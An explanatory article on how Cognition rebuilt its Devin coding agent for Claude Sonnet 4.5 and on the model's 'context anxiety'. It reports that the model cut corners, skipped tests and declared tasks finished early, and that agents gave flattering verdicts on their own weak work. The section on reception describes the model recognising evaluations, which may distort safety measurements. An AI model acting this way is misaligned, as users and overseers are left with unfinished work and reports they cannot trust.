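# Cognition's Rebuilding of Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "Context Anxiety"

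## What is Devin, and why did Cognition rebuild it for a new model?

Devin is an AI system that writes and repairs software, made by Cognition, a company in San Francisco. On 29 September 2025, the AI developer Anthropic released a new language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cognition published an account of why it had rebuilt Devin around that model. Cognition's engineers had seen Sonnet 4.5 keep track of how much room it had left to work in, and sometimes hurry or stop early when it estimated that little was left. They had not noticed this in earlier models. Cognition called it "context anxiety", a label for the behaviour and not a claim about feelings. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from the engineers' descriptions and a few numbers from Cognition's internal tests.

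### How a coding agent fills its context window

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including those it writes. In 2025 the standard window for Anthropic's Sonnet models was 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* announced an optional window of a million tokens, with input priced at double the rate for prompts over 200,000.

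An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, such as running a command, receives the result, and chooses again. The model can only produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, carries out the commands. The harness also runs the loop, supplies tools and instructions, and manages the context window. The model retains nothing between steps, so at each step the harness sends it the session so far, which grows as each new result is added to the end.

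Suppose an online shop shows delivery dates one day early to customers in Japan, and someone asks an agent to fix it. With invented but plausible numbers, the session might go like this:

| Step | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The harness supplies instructions and descriptions of the tools | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The user pastes in the bug report | 500 | 15,500 |
| The agent searches the code and opens six files | 42,000 | 57,500 |
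| It runs the tests and gets a long log of failures | 38,000 | 95,500 |
| It reasons about the cause and edits two files | 9,500 | 105,000 |
| It runs the tests again and finds a new failure | 38,000 | 143,000 |
| It opens the source code of the calendar library | 37,000 | 180,000 |

Only 20,000 tokens remain, and the next test log needs 38,000. The harness can now use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary so that the same agent can continue. If a 3,000-token summary replaces all the files, logs and edits, the session shrinks to 18,500 tokens, but detail is lost. If the summary omits the fact that the calendar library counts days from midnight in London, the agent may have to find that out again.

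A larger window delays the problem, but long sessions cost more and can make a model's work worse. In an October 2026 talk, Drew Breunig listed four ways this happens. In one, the model keeps referring back to an early error. In another, unnecessary material makes its answers worse.

### Cognition and Devin

Cognition (2026) dates its start to January 2024. Its founders, Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan, had all won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. They introduced Devin in March 2024. A user describes a task, and Devin works on it on its own computer, which has a command line, a code editor and a web browser. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the user's team can accept ("merge") or reject. The first version scored 13.86% on a benchmark of real problem reports from software projects, according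 to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). That was weak by later standards but far above the previous best for a system working unassisted. Investors valued the company at $10.2 billion in September 2025. In December 2026 Cognition announced new funding at a valuation of $78 billion, with revenue running at over $1.4 billion a year.

Devin uses more than one model. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) described a system that calls on models separately to plan, act, evaluate and use tools. According to the review, the commercial version included models that Cognition had trained further on its own data. VentureBeat reported that the early Devin used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but could not establish what powered Devin 2.0 at its release in April 2025. There is no full public list of the Claude models in Devin, but Cognition has named one,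 Sonnet 3.6, which it used when it opened Devin to general customers in December 2024.

Sonnet 3.6 is the common name for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, and Cognition has compared later models with it ever since. In Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, an interview with Wu and Yan, Wu recalled it as the biggest leap the company had seen on its tests. He said that once Cognition's own engineers began using it, they merged 3.5 times as many pull requests a week because they could hand over so many more tasks. Silas Alberti, the company's head of research, explained in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) that this was the first model that could reliably use one tool after another and keep track of a task with several steps. An agent needs that ability to be of much use, even if it writes individual functions well.

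### The release of 29 September 2025

Cognition published two posts that day. Theodor Marcu (2025) wrote in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* that the model was available in Devin immediately and that its behaviour had made Cognition rethink how it built the product. He pointed readers to a longer post, "Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges", which described the behaviour in detail.

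Cognition released the rebuilt version as "Agent Preview" and let users who preferred the old Devin keep it. Yan has described a simpler routine for new models, in which Cognition usually makes the swap on the first day if it is confident that the new model is strictly better. The two versions of Devin seem to have run side by side for nearly three months. On 19 December 2025, Cognition moved all its enterprise customers to the newest Devin and removed "Agent (old)" from the menu (Cognition, 2025).

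Marcu wrote that the company had been testing the model internally over "the past few days". He did not say when the rebuilding began. A few days is enough to notice odd behaviour, especially for engineers who use the product all day, but it leaves little time to work out how often the behaviour occurs or on what kinds of task.

### What the performance figures measure

Cognition reported that it had made Devin over twice as fast and 12% better on its "Junior Developer Evals", a set of internal tests, and that planning performance had risen by 18%. It also said multi-hour sessions had become dramatically faster and more reliable, but gave no figure.

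Cognition has described its internal tests in general terms. Wu told Anthropic that one measures how well a model handles the mechanics of editing a file, another measures how well it finds the files relevant to a reported problem, and others cover complete software engineering jobs. An older suite, from 2024, is better documented. One of its tasks asked Devin to build a dashboard of server measurements from a live data feed. During the task, a simulated user asked for a particular password. A second agent then logged in, checked such things as whether the dashboard had more than five graphs, and gave a score between 0 and 1, which Cognition averaged over several attempts. Cognition has not said whether the Junior Developer Evals work the same way. If they do, a 12% gain could mean more partial credit per task rather than more tasks finished.

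Cognition also did not publish the tasks, how many there were, how often Devin attempted each, or which model the old Devin was running. Nor is it clear whether the percentages are relative gains or percentage points. If the old version scored 50%, a relative gain of 12% takes it to 56%, while a gain of 12 percentage points takes it to 62%. With 100 tasks attempted once each and scores around 50%, the standard error on the difference between two versions is about seven points, so a six-point gain would be indistinguishable from luck and a twelve-point gain would be suggestive at best. Repeated attempts or a larger suite would shrink that error, so the figures may be solid, but outsiders cannot tell without these details.

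Cognition's published results don't show how much of Devin's improvement came from the new model and how much from the new harness. Marcu's post quotes Wu as saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised Devin's end-to-end scores by 12%, but Cognition's summary gives the same 12% for the new Agent Preview, which combined the new model with a new harness. Separating the two effects would require testing the new model in the old harness and, ideally, the old model in the new harness. Cognition released neither result. The doubling of speed is also hard to attribute, because a faster model, a leaner harness, and the model's habit of running several commands at once could each produce it.

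Cognition's staff do not rely heavily on such scores. "We trust no eval," Alberti said in 2026, explaining that models had often done very well on a benchmark and then performed badly in use. The company has its most discerning developers try each new model on a real day's work and asks whether they would keep the code. Another check is how often customers merge Devin's pull requests. A review republished by WWT, a Cognition partner, put that share at 67%, up from 34% a year earlier. The increase reflects a year of changes to Devin, and it is not known how much of it came from the September rebuild.

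Cognition was also an Anthropic customer, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* printed Wu's statement, with the 18% and 12% figures, among its customer testimonials. The figures therefore appeared in both companies' announcements, but both times they came from Cognition. Another testimonial came from the head of Windsurf, a coding-tool company that Cognition had agreed to buy that July. Yan has said that Anthropic sent engineers to try out new capabilities with his team, and that examples Cognition sent back improved later models. The relationship is not exclusive, as Cognition had early access to OpenAI's o1 a year earlier and published its review the day that model came out.

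A customer in that position has reasons to speak well of its supplier, so Cognition's favourable numbers warrant some caution. Its unflattering observations warrant less, because reporting publicly that the new model cut corners gained it no obvious favour with Anthropic. But Cognition sells a harness, so it also had a commercial interest in saying that the model needed a carefully rebuilt one.

### Why Cognition did not simply swap the model in

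Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 worked in ways that, in the words of the longer post, "broke our assumptions about how agents should be architected". Anthropic, by contrast, recommended the model to everyone as a "drop-in replacement" for its predecessor, at the same price.

Wu says that even a better model needs different software around it because nearly everything in this harness fits a particular model: the wording of the prompts, the definitions of the tools, the handling of the context window, and the monitoring that catches an agent going off course. He estimates that 50 to 70 engineers at Cognition work on the harness. The company had the same problem when it tested o1 in 2024. It found that asking the model to "think out loud", a standard technique with earlier models, often gave worse results than asking for only the final answer. Repeating instructions for emphasis, which had also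 made sense with earlier models, hurt results too.

Microsoft (2026) found something similar with two later Claude models. With the prompt unchanged, Sonnet 5 used more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and did worse in most of the scenarios tested. But Sonnet 5 did better at upgrading projects for SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for internal websites, where it passed one of the checks in every run and Sonnet 4.6 passed it in 60% of runs. A team that switched models based on either result alone would have been wrong about the other kind of work.

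Most of the trouble with Sonnet 4.5 was in managing the context window, which is normally the harness's job. In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, a thread posted on the day of the release, Tim Kellogg (2025) gave two reasons for the rebuild: the model was aware of its own context length and summarised aggressively near the end, and it wrote its thoughts and observations into files. A harness like Devin's already handled summaries and memory, but now the model was handling them too, on its own schedule and by its own estimate of the space left. In the online shop example, the harness might be ready to compact the session at 180,000 tokens and carry on with the failing test, but that doesn't help if the model has already started wrapping up at 150,000.

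## What is context anxiety, and how did Cognition counter it?

Cognition's engineers based their description of context anxiety on sessions they watched. They did not publish how often it happened or how full the context window was when it began.

### What the engineers saw

The early signs were harmless. As the model approached what it took to be its context limit, it summarised its progress without being asked and became more decisive about making fixes to finish the task. An agent that is about to run out of context should do both, because Anthropic's API returns an error if a request and its reply would together exceed the context window. An agent whose harness cannot compact the session might then stop with its files half edited.

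But Sonnet 4.5 also behaved this way when it had plenty of space left. Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Cognition's researchers had seen it cut corners or leave tasks unfinished because it wrongly judged that it was running out of space. It consistently underestimated how much space remained, and Cognition said it was "very precise about these wrong estimates".

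In the online shop example, the session has used 143,000 tokens after the second test run, which leaves 57,000. The calendar library's source code takes 37,000, so it would fit. But suppose the model estimates that only 21,400 tokens remain. By that estimate, it has no room to open the library or run the tests again. Without reading the library code that would have explained the bug, it adds one day to every delivery date in Japan, skips the tests and reports the bug fixed. Customers in Australia still see the wrong date.

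### Anthropic's budget messages

Cognition's engineers noticed during testing that the model was aware of its context window, a feature Anthropic had built in deliberately. Anthropic announced it in *Context management* on the day of the model's release, along with tools for clearing old results from a session and storing information outside the window.

According to the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the API gave the model its total token budget at the start of a conversation. This was 200,000 tokens as standard, 500,000 for enterprise customers of the Claude.ai chat product, and a million for developers who opted into the 1M-token beta. After each tool call, such as running a command or opening a file, the API added a line stating how many tokens the session had used and how many remained (in Anthropic's example, 35,000 of 200,000 used and 165,000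 remaining).

These lines became part of the model's input. Without them, a model has to judge how long a session is from the session itself, which Anthropic compared to competing in a cooking show without a clock. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model to use the figures to keep working on a task until the end.

Cognition saw nearly the opposite. The two accounts can both be true, because a model that has learned to pace its work by a budget can finish too early or too late. Anthropic did not describe the training in enough detail to show whether that is what happened.

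Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices*, a guide to writing prompts, advised developers whose harness compacts the session to tell Claude so, because otherwise it might "naturally try to wrap up work" near the limit. This suggests a second mistake, separate from misjudging how many tokens remain. Even a model that knows the exact number may treat the end of the window as the end of the job, when a harness like Devin's can continue the work after compaction.

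Kellogg guessed that the habit arose because Anthropic had trained the ways of Claude Code, its own coding agent, into the model. Summarising heavily near the limit makes sense if the surrounding software then clears out the old material. In another developer's software, the model might write the same summary when nothing was about to be cleared. This was an impression on the day of release, but it fits what Cognition saw and would explain why a habit that was useful in one product caused trouble in another.

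### Reminders at the start and the end

As one countermeasure, Cognition reminded the model at both the start and the end of the conversation not to wrap up early.

The harness can add such a line after the latest result each time it sends the session to the model. The position probably matters, because a reminder at the end is among the last things the model reads before it chooses its next action. By the time a session reaches 150,000 tokens, an instruction at the start is followed by well over 100,000 tokens of files and logs.

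A sample prompt in Anthropic's guide shows what such a reminder might contain. It starts with an explanation that the harness will compact the context automatically, so the model can keep working indefinitely. Instructions follow to save progress near the limit and never to stop a task early because of the token budget. The explanation fits the guide's general advice to give reasons along with instructions. For example, an instruction never to use ellipses works better if it adds that a speech program will read the text aloud and cannot pronounce them.

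A prompt like this also makes a wrong estimate less harmful. A model that thinks it has to finish before the window fills may skip the proper fix if it underestimates the remaining space by 35,000 tokens. If it thinks it only has to save its notes by then, the same error just makes it save them earlier than necessary.

However, budget messages can undermine a prompt that tells the model not to worry about its remaining context, because they show it a lower number after nearly every action. Prompts can also give the model a reason to keep watching the limit. Another sample in the same guide encourages it to spend its entire context on the task, but warns it not to run out with a lot of uncommitted work.

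### A million-token window that stops at 200,000

Cognition's other countermeasure was to make the context limit appear larger to the model. The engineers switched on the 1M-token beta but capped Devin's actual use at 200,000 tokens. Cognition called this an "unexpected trick" and said the model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts or loss of quality.

Take a session that has reached 170,000 tokens:

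| | Standard window | 1M-token beta, capped by Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget given to the model | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens used so far | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| Tokens remaining, according to the API | 30,000 | 830,000 |
| Share of the budget used | 85% | 17% |
| Tokens left before Devin stops | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The last row is the same in both columns. Devin has no more room than before, but the model has no reason to hurry.

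It is reasonable to infer that the trick works by raising the token budget stated to the model. Anthropic's documentation listed a million tokens as the total given to a model in the beta, and Cognition described the result as a model that "thinks it has plenty of runway". But the beta may have changed something else about how Anthropic ran the model. A cleaner test would keep the beta on and tell the model in the prompt that its limit was 200,000 tokens. If the shortcuts came back, the stated limit would be the likely cause. Cognition did not report trying this.

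The cap made sense because of how Anthropic priced the beta in 2025. Up to 200,000 tokens, a request cost the same with the beta as without it. Above that, input cost twice as much and output one and a half times as much. The access requirement mattered less. Only organisations in the API's "usage tier 4", or with custom rate limits, could use the beta, but Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that tier 4 meant having bought at least $400 of API credit, a trivial sum for a company like Cognition.

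For requests over 200,000 tokens, Willison listed Sonnet 4's prices as $6 per million input tokens and $22.50 per million output tokens. Sonnet 4.5 kept Sonnet 4's standard prices of $3 and $15. At these rates, the input for a 199,000-token request costs about 60 cents, and the input for a 201,000-token request costs about $1.21. Over thirty steps, input would cost about $36 just above the threshold and $18 just below it, before any discount for repeated text. By stopping at 200,000 tokens, Cognition got the larger stated budget without paying the surcharge, and avoided the decline in quality that very long sessions can bring.

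Anthropic later removed this reason for a cap. In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, it announced that those two later models would have the full window at standard prices.

The arrangement probably also made harness mistakes less serious. If Devin let a session run slightly past 200,000 tokens, the API would return an error with the standard window, but would accept the request at the higher price with the beta on.

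Hiding the real limit also has a drawback: when the model appears to have 830,000 tokens left, it has no cue to record its progress before Devin steps in at 200,000. Cognition had noticed that Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes to itself near the end of its window, and the trick presumably reduced some of this useful note-taking along with the rushing. The harness then has to save whatever the next stretch of work will need.

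### Why were the estimates wrong?

If the API gave the model exact counts, it is odd that the model got them wrong. The precision of its answers doesn't explain this, because a language model can produce an exact-looking figure whether or not it was given the number. Cognition did not say how it obtained the model's estimates, how large the errors were, or what budget information the model had at the time.

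Perhaps the counts never reached the model in Devin. Anthropic's documentation described the normal behaviour of its API, but Cognition had its own harness and may have set things up differently. If the 1M-token trick worked by raising the stated budget, the model must have received the total somehow. It could still have lacked the running updates and had to guess how much it had used.

That would explain both observations. Suppose a session has used 120,000 tokens but the model's estimate is 180,000. In the standard 200,000-token window, its estimate of the tokens remaining would be 20,000 instead of 80,000, and it would start to wrap up. With a budget of a million tokens, the same error would give an estimate of 820,000 instead of 880,000, so the model would have no reason to wrap up.

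Another possible explanation is that Cognition may have tested a different version of the model from the one Anthropic documented. Marcu described several days of internal testing in a post on release day, so at least some of the work predates the model's public release. The documentation dates from October. Anthropic could have added or corrected the messages in between, but neither company has said that it did.

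The model may also have estimated how much room it had left between updates. The API refreshed the count only after a tool call, and the model can write a lot before the next one. In the shop example, it uses 9,500 tokens to reason about the bug and edit two files. But an out-of-date count overstates the remaining room, whereas Cognition's model underestimated it. For this explanation to hold, the model would have to consistently overcount its own writing.

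Compaction could make a model underestimate how many tokens it has left. Suppose the harness shrinks the shop session from 180,000 tokens to 18,500, but the summary repeats an old message that only 20,000 tokens remain. The true figure is now 181,500. A model that relied on the old message would give a precise estimate that was much too low. The next tool call should provide an updated count, so compaction could explain a lasting error only if the updates were missing or the model ignored them.

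None of these explanations is established. Comparing the API's messages with the model's own estimates would probably settle the question, but Cognition did not publish a log of both.

Correct counts might not have cured the behaviour. To decide whether to start a task, a model needs an estimate of how many tokens the task will take as well as a count of how many are left. A model with exactly 57,000 tokens left will still not open the calendar library if it expects that to take 80,000. *Lost in Context*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that context anxiety comes partly from models' inability to estimate how many tokens a task requires. Some reasoning models failed at problems they were capable of solving because they doubted themselves too early.

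### Planning for two sets of summaries

Cognition concluded that its token budgets, which set how much of the context window each part of a job may use, now had to account for the model's own awareness of that window. Its engineers had to work out when the model would summarise unprompted and when the harness had to step in.

Before Sonnet 4.5, a developer needed only one threshold, the point at which the harness compacted the session. Compacting at 180,000 tokens, as assumed earlier, is too late for a model that starts wrapping up its work at 150,000.

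The developer could lower the threshold to 130,000 tokens so that compaction always comes first, but the harness would then compact more often. If a long job produces 600,000 tokens of files, logs and reasoning, and each compaction brings the session back to 18,500, a harness that compacts at 180,000 does so three times, while one that compacts at 130,000 does so five times. Each extra summary could lose a detail such as the calendar library's use of London midnight.

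Alternatively, the harness could use the model's summary instead of writing its own. That would save work if the summary were good enough to continue from, but a summary prompted by the apparent end of a job may leave out what an agent would need to carry on. The developer would also have to predict when the model would write the summary, which is hard if the model's estimate of its remaining space is wrong by an unknown amount.

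The 1M-token trick avoids most of this. If the model starts to wrap up when it estimates that it has used a large share of its token budget, a budget of a million moves that point far beyond the 200,000 tokens at which Devin stops. The harness can then go back to compacting the session at a single threshold.

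## How did the model take notes, test its work and run commands in parallel?

Sonnet 4.5 often saved summaries to files unprompted, whereas compaction preserves information from a long session by putting a summary in the context window. Cognition's engineers also saw the model run several commands at once and test its code more readily than earlier models did. As with context anxiety, they described what they saw in sessions but published no counts.

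### Notes the model wrote for itself

The model wrote summaries and documentation to files without being asked, partly for its own later use. Nolan reported that this was more noticeable near the end of the context window. A file remains after the harness clears or compacts the session, so an agent can open it later and continue from there.

Devin already had its own memory systems, some of which would be unnecessary if the model could keep track of a long job by itself. Cognition's engineers therefore tried directing the agent to use the notes it had already written. The notes helped in some cases, but they left out details and worked less well than Devin's existing systems, which Cognition kept. Cognition gave no figures for the comparison.

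In the online shop example, suppose the bug report also includes an instruction not to change the dates on orders customers have already placed. In its notes, the model describes the task as "fix delivery dates that are a day early". After the harness clears the session, an agent working from that note might recalculate the delivery date on every order in the database. Nothing in the note shows that a condition is missing, so the agent has no reason to look for the original request.

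A harness can prevent this loss by copying the user's request word for word into each new stretch of work. Deciding which discoveries to keep is harder, because it means guessing what will matter later. For example, the calendar library's use of London midnight may seem unimportant until a test fails for Australia.

*Official Claude Prompting*, a guide for users, gives nearly the opposite advice, telling readers not to waste time trying to preserve context. It quotes Anthropic's view that Claude 4.5 models are "extremely effective at discovering state from the local filesystem". This advice and Cognition's experience can both be right. An agent can recover a lot by reading the edited code and the tests on disk, but it usually can't recover the user's exact request or the reasons for abandoning an earlier fix unless someone wrote them down.

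Zencoder, which sells a competing coding agent, was also wary of relying on summaries. Its *Sonnet 4.5 Review* warned that in long jobs without a strong harness, even the best models work mainly from summaries of their latest output, so they produce code that seems to work but doesn't fit together. Zencoder recommended agreeing on a detailed written specification with the model at the start.

### Anthropic's memory tool

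On the day it released Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also gave developers an official way for the model to keep notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that persists between sessions. The model asks to create, read, update or delete a file, and the developer's software carries out the request. Anthropic says that when the tool is on, Claude checks the directory before starting a task and saves what it learns as it works.

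That check at the start is the main difference from the notes Cognition saw. An agent that writes a summary somewhere in a project folder may never open it again, and a person may later have to delete it from the pull request. The memory tool gives notes a fixed place and makes reading them part of the routine. But the model still chooses what to write, so its notes may still leave out details.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that clearing old tool results from the session improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29% over the baseline. Combining this with the memory tool improved it by 39%. If both are relative gains, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone (1.39 divided by 1.29). Anthropic did not report a result for the memory tool alone. The gains could be different for a coding agent like Devin,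 since these were search tasks.

Anthropic's prompting guide suggests another way to carry work across several context windows, which is to write tests and setup scripts in the first window and work through a to-do list in later ones. Tests can serve as notes that an agent can check. If an agent wrongly notes that it has corrected the delivery dates, a good test will still fail.

### Testing its own code

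Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 often wrote and ran short scripts and tests to get feedback on its work. In the shop example, the agent could write a ten-line script that calculates the delivery date for an order placed in Tokyo at 8 a.m. Its output takes a few dozen tokens, while the full test log takes 38,000.

In Marcu's announcement, Wu credited this testing with letting Devin run longer and handle harder tasks. Early checks matter more in long sessions because later work builds on earlier work. Suppose each of 40 steps independently has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake that would go unnoticed without quick tests. The chance of finishing with no unnoticed mistakes is about 45% without the tests, and about 67% if they catch half of the mistakes.

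Cognition thought the model showed decent judgement about when to check its work, but it could overcomplicate debugging. In one case, two servers on the same machine were trying to use the same port, a numbered channel for network traffic that normally only one program can use at a time. The model wrote a convoluted script instead of simply stopping one of the servers. Cognition did not describe a specific countermeasure.

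Testing can't always prevent this, because the elaborate script and the simple solution both pass a test that only checks whether the error is gone. The script also leaves the user with more code to review and maintain.

The model also didn't always write tests. One programmer asked both Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex to add a search feature to an application. Sonnet 4.5 finished in about three minutes, but the feature was broken and had no tests, although the project's rules required them. GPT-5-Codex took about 20 minutes and produced a working feature with tests. This is a single comparison, but it shows that users could not count on Sonnet 4.5 to write tests as Cognition described.

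Another problem is that the same model writes the code and the tests. An agent that wrongly adds one day to every delivery date in Japan may also write a test that checks for the extra day. The test would then pass, and the agent would report success.

### Agents that praise their own work

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a related problem. When he asked agents to evaluate their own work, they tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. This was worst in matters of taste, such as web page design, which no test can settle. But agents also sometimes showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

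To fix this, the engineer had a separate agent judge the work. A planner agent expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator tested it in a browser as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria for a single part of the program. The evaluator also graded broader qualities, such as functionality and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

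He compared this arrangement with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable at first, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The three agents' version had some flaws and cost more than 20 times as much, but he could play the game. Because the planner had written a much fuller specification for the second version, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

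The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and revised its instructions, but some bugs still got through after several rounds. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

These experiments used the later models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so they do not measure how well Sonnet 4.5 judged its own work. They do suggest that besides running tests, an agent has to choose the right ones and take failures seriously. With Opus 4.6, the engineer found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably, but still useful for harder ones.

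Cognition has since made Devin's testing easier to inspect. Its *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* advertises that Devin tests an application in its own browser and records itself clicking through what it built. Anyone watching the recording can see whether the feature works without relying on Devin's verdict.

### Running several commands at once

Sonnet 4.5 also tended to request several actions in one step, such as opening a group of files or running multiple commands. Cognition considered this an improvement on what Devin could already do in parallel.

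In the shop example, the agent opens six files. If the model takes five seconds to choose an action and the computer takes one second to open a file, opening them one at a time takes 36 seconds. Requesting all six together takes little more than six seconds. Requesting them together also reduces processing, because the harness sends the whole session to the model at every step. If each file contains 7,000 tokens, the six separate requests use 198,000 input tokens in total, while the single request uses 15,500. This only works for actions that don't depend on each other, so the agent still has to make an edit before testing it.

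If the agent needs all six files, both methods add the same number of tokens to the context window. Reading in parallel just adds them sooner. But an agent that opens one file at a time might find the relevant code in the second and never open the other four. An agent that requests all six at once has to take them all. The rest of the session could then go like this:

| Tokens used after each stage | Six files at once | Only the two needed |
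|---|---|---|
| Reading the files | 57,500 | 29,500 |
| First test run, two edits and second test run | 143,000 | 115,000 |
| Opening the calendar library | 180,000 | 152,000 |
| Third test run | 218,000 | 190,000 |

The four unnecessary files push the third test run past the 200,000-token limit. They can also bring on context anxiety sooner. If the model starts to wrap up at 150,000 tokens, the agent that read six files has 7,000 tokens left before that point after its second test run, while the agent that read two has 35,000.

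Other developers noticed the parallel work too. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the instructions in two versions of Claude Code and found that the newer one no longer had a special tool for making a batch of edits. It also reported that Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to run operations simultaneously without such a tool. A Windsurf testimonial that Anthropic published at the launch praised the model for "maximizing actions per context window", the same phrase that Cognition used in its own post. Cognition already owned Windsurf, so the testimonial is weaker as independent evidence.

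Earlier Claude models already had some of these habits. In an August 2025 version of its prompting guide, before Sonnet 4.5 came out, Anthropic wrote that Claude 4 models were good at using tools in parallel without prompting, and that a short instruction to run independent operations together could raise the rate of parallel tool use to nearly 100%. The guide also said that these models sometimes created temporary files for testing. Cognition may therefore have seen existing habits become stronger, or become noticeable in Devin for the first time.

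Cognition later trained two small models, SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini, to find relevant code by running many searches at once. They work in Windsurf as a subagent, a helper that the main agent can call for part of a task. A subagent can read many files in its own context window and return only the useful parts, which keeps the main agent's window from filling up. In the shop example, it could open all six files and return the two that matter. Cognition reported that the models found code as well as leading coding models did, in about a tenth of the time.

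### Did the habits come from Claude Code?

Kellogg guessed from the model's note files and heavy summarising that Anthropic had trained it in Claude Code's ways of working. Subagents have separate context windows, so one way they can share information is by writing files for each other to read. A model trained to work like this might also write files when working alone in Devin.

Kellogg inferred this from Cognition's description and gave no other evidence, though there is some circumstantial support. Claude Code prompts the model to write the summary for compaction, and a model trained on many such sessions could learn to start summarising unprompted. Anthropic also removed the batch-edit tool, which suggests that it adapted Claude Code to the new model's strengths, though it could have done so without training the model in Claude Code.

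The note-taking is a weaker match. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes CLAUDE.md files, which hold users' instructions, from "auto memory", which holds Claude's own notes. But auto memory seems to have come later. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* says that Claude used to rely on CLAUDE.md and lists memory among the newer additions. If it did come later, the notes that Cognition saw in September 2025 did not copy an existing Claude Code feature.

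A model rewarded for finishing long coding tasks in almost any harness might learn the same habits, even if it never ran in Claude Code. Notes help when a session outgrows the context window, tests catch mistakes, and parallel commands save time. To tell the explanations apart, Anthropic could train two otherwise identical models, one with Claude Code sessions and one without, and run both in an unfamiliar harness. If only the model trained on those sessions started summarising unprompted near the context limit, Kellogg would probably be right.

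## How were the observations received, and did the behaviour last?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quoted Cognition's post among the first reactions to the launch. On 6 October 2025, Nolan's Fortune article combined the post with a finding from the model's system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the release. According to the system card, Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that evaluators were testing it.

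### Is context awareness like recognising a test?

During a test for political flattery, the model told the evaluators that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest. Similar behaviour appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Nolan attributed both this behaviour and the model's awareness of its context window to greater "situational awareness".

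The model normally receives its token budget through the API, but it has to infer that it is being tested from clues such as an implausible request. Misjudging the budget only makes its work worse, whereas recognising a test may make it behave better than usual, which makes the results unreliable. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

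The grouping is broadly fair, because in both cases the model responds to its own circumstances as well as to the task. But the two behaviours may not depend on the same ability. Reading a number from a message takes little insight, and Sonnet 4.5 was consistently wrong about its remaining tokens even though it was often right about tests. The comparison would be closer if the token counts never reached the model in Devin, because it would then have had to infer the remaining space from the session.

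A test that ends after 20,000 tokens can't show how a model behaves at 150,000, so a model may do well in short tests and still cut corners in long sessions.

### Why Anthropic used context resets

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran, the Anthropic engineer who ran the evaluator experiments, confirmed the behaviour. He wrote that in earlier testing Sonnet 4.5 had shown context anxiety so strongly that compaction alone was not enough for good performance on long tasks. Anthropic saw this in its own harness, so the behaviour was not unique to Devin.

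Anthropic's solution was the context reset, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a new agent from a written handoff. In the harness that used these resets, one agent broke a specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session.

According to Rajasekaran, context anxiety can persist because compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. The online shop example shows one way this could happen. At 143,000 tokens, the agent starts to wrap up. The harness then compacts the session to 18,500 tokens, which leaves plenty of room again. But the model was already wrapping up when it wrote the summary, so it might describe the fix as complete and the failing test as minor. The same agent continues from that summary and reports the bug fixed.

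With a reset, the handoff lists the user's request, the edits so far, the failing test and the next step, which is to open the calendar library. A fresh agent reads this at the start of its session. It has no long history, and its task is to do the next step.

A reset only works if the handoff contains enough for the next agent to continue, and a rushing agent can write a bad handoff as easily as a bad summary. Dividing the job into features first probably helps, because the agent can then hand off at a planned point and the task list shows what remains.

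Resets also make the harness more complicated, use more tokens and take more time. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends having a fresh agent review the progress notes and run a basic test before it builds anything new. Suppose the shop agent starts with 18,500 tokens of instructions and handoff, then uses 14,000 to reopen the two edited files and 38,000 to run the tests. It has used 70,500 tokens, over a third of the standard window, before making any progress.

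### Opus 4.5 and the "dead weight"

Rajasekaran found that Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, "largely removed that behavior on its own". He dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

Two other Anthropic articles, *Scaling Managed Agents* and *Agent Harness Design* (2026), make the stronger claim that the behaviour was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". Lance Martin co-wrote the first and wrote the second, and both seem to describe the same harness work as Rajasekaran, so they add little independent evidence. "Largely removed" is the safer description. Anthropic published no rate of early stopping for either model.

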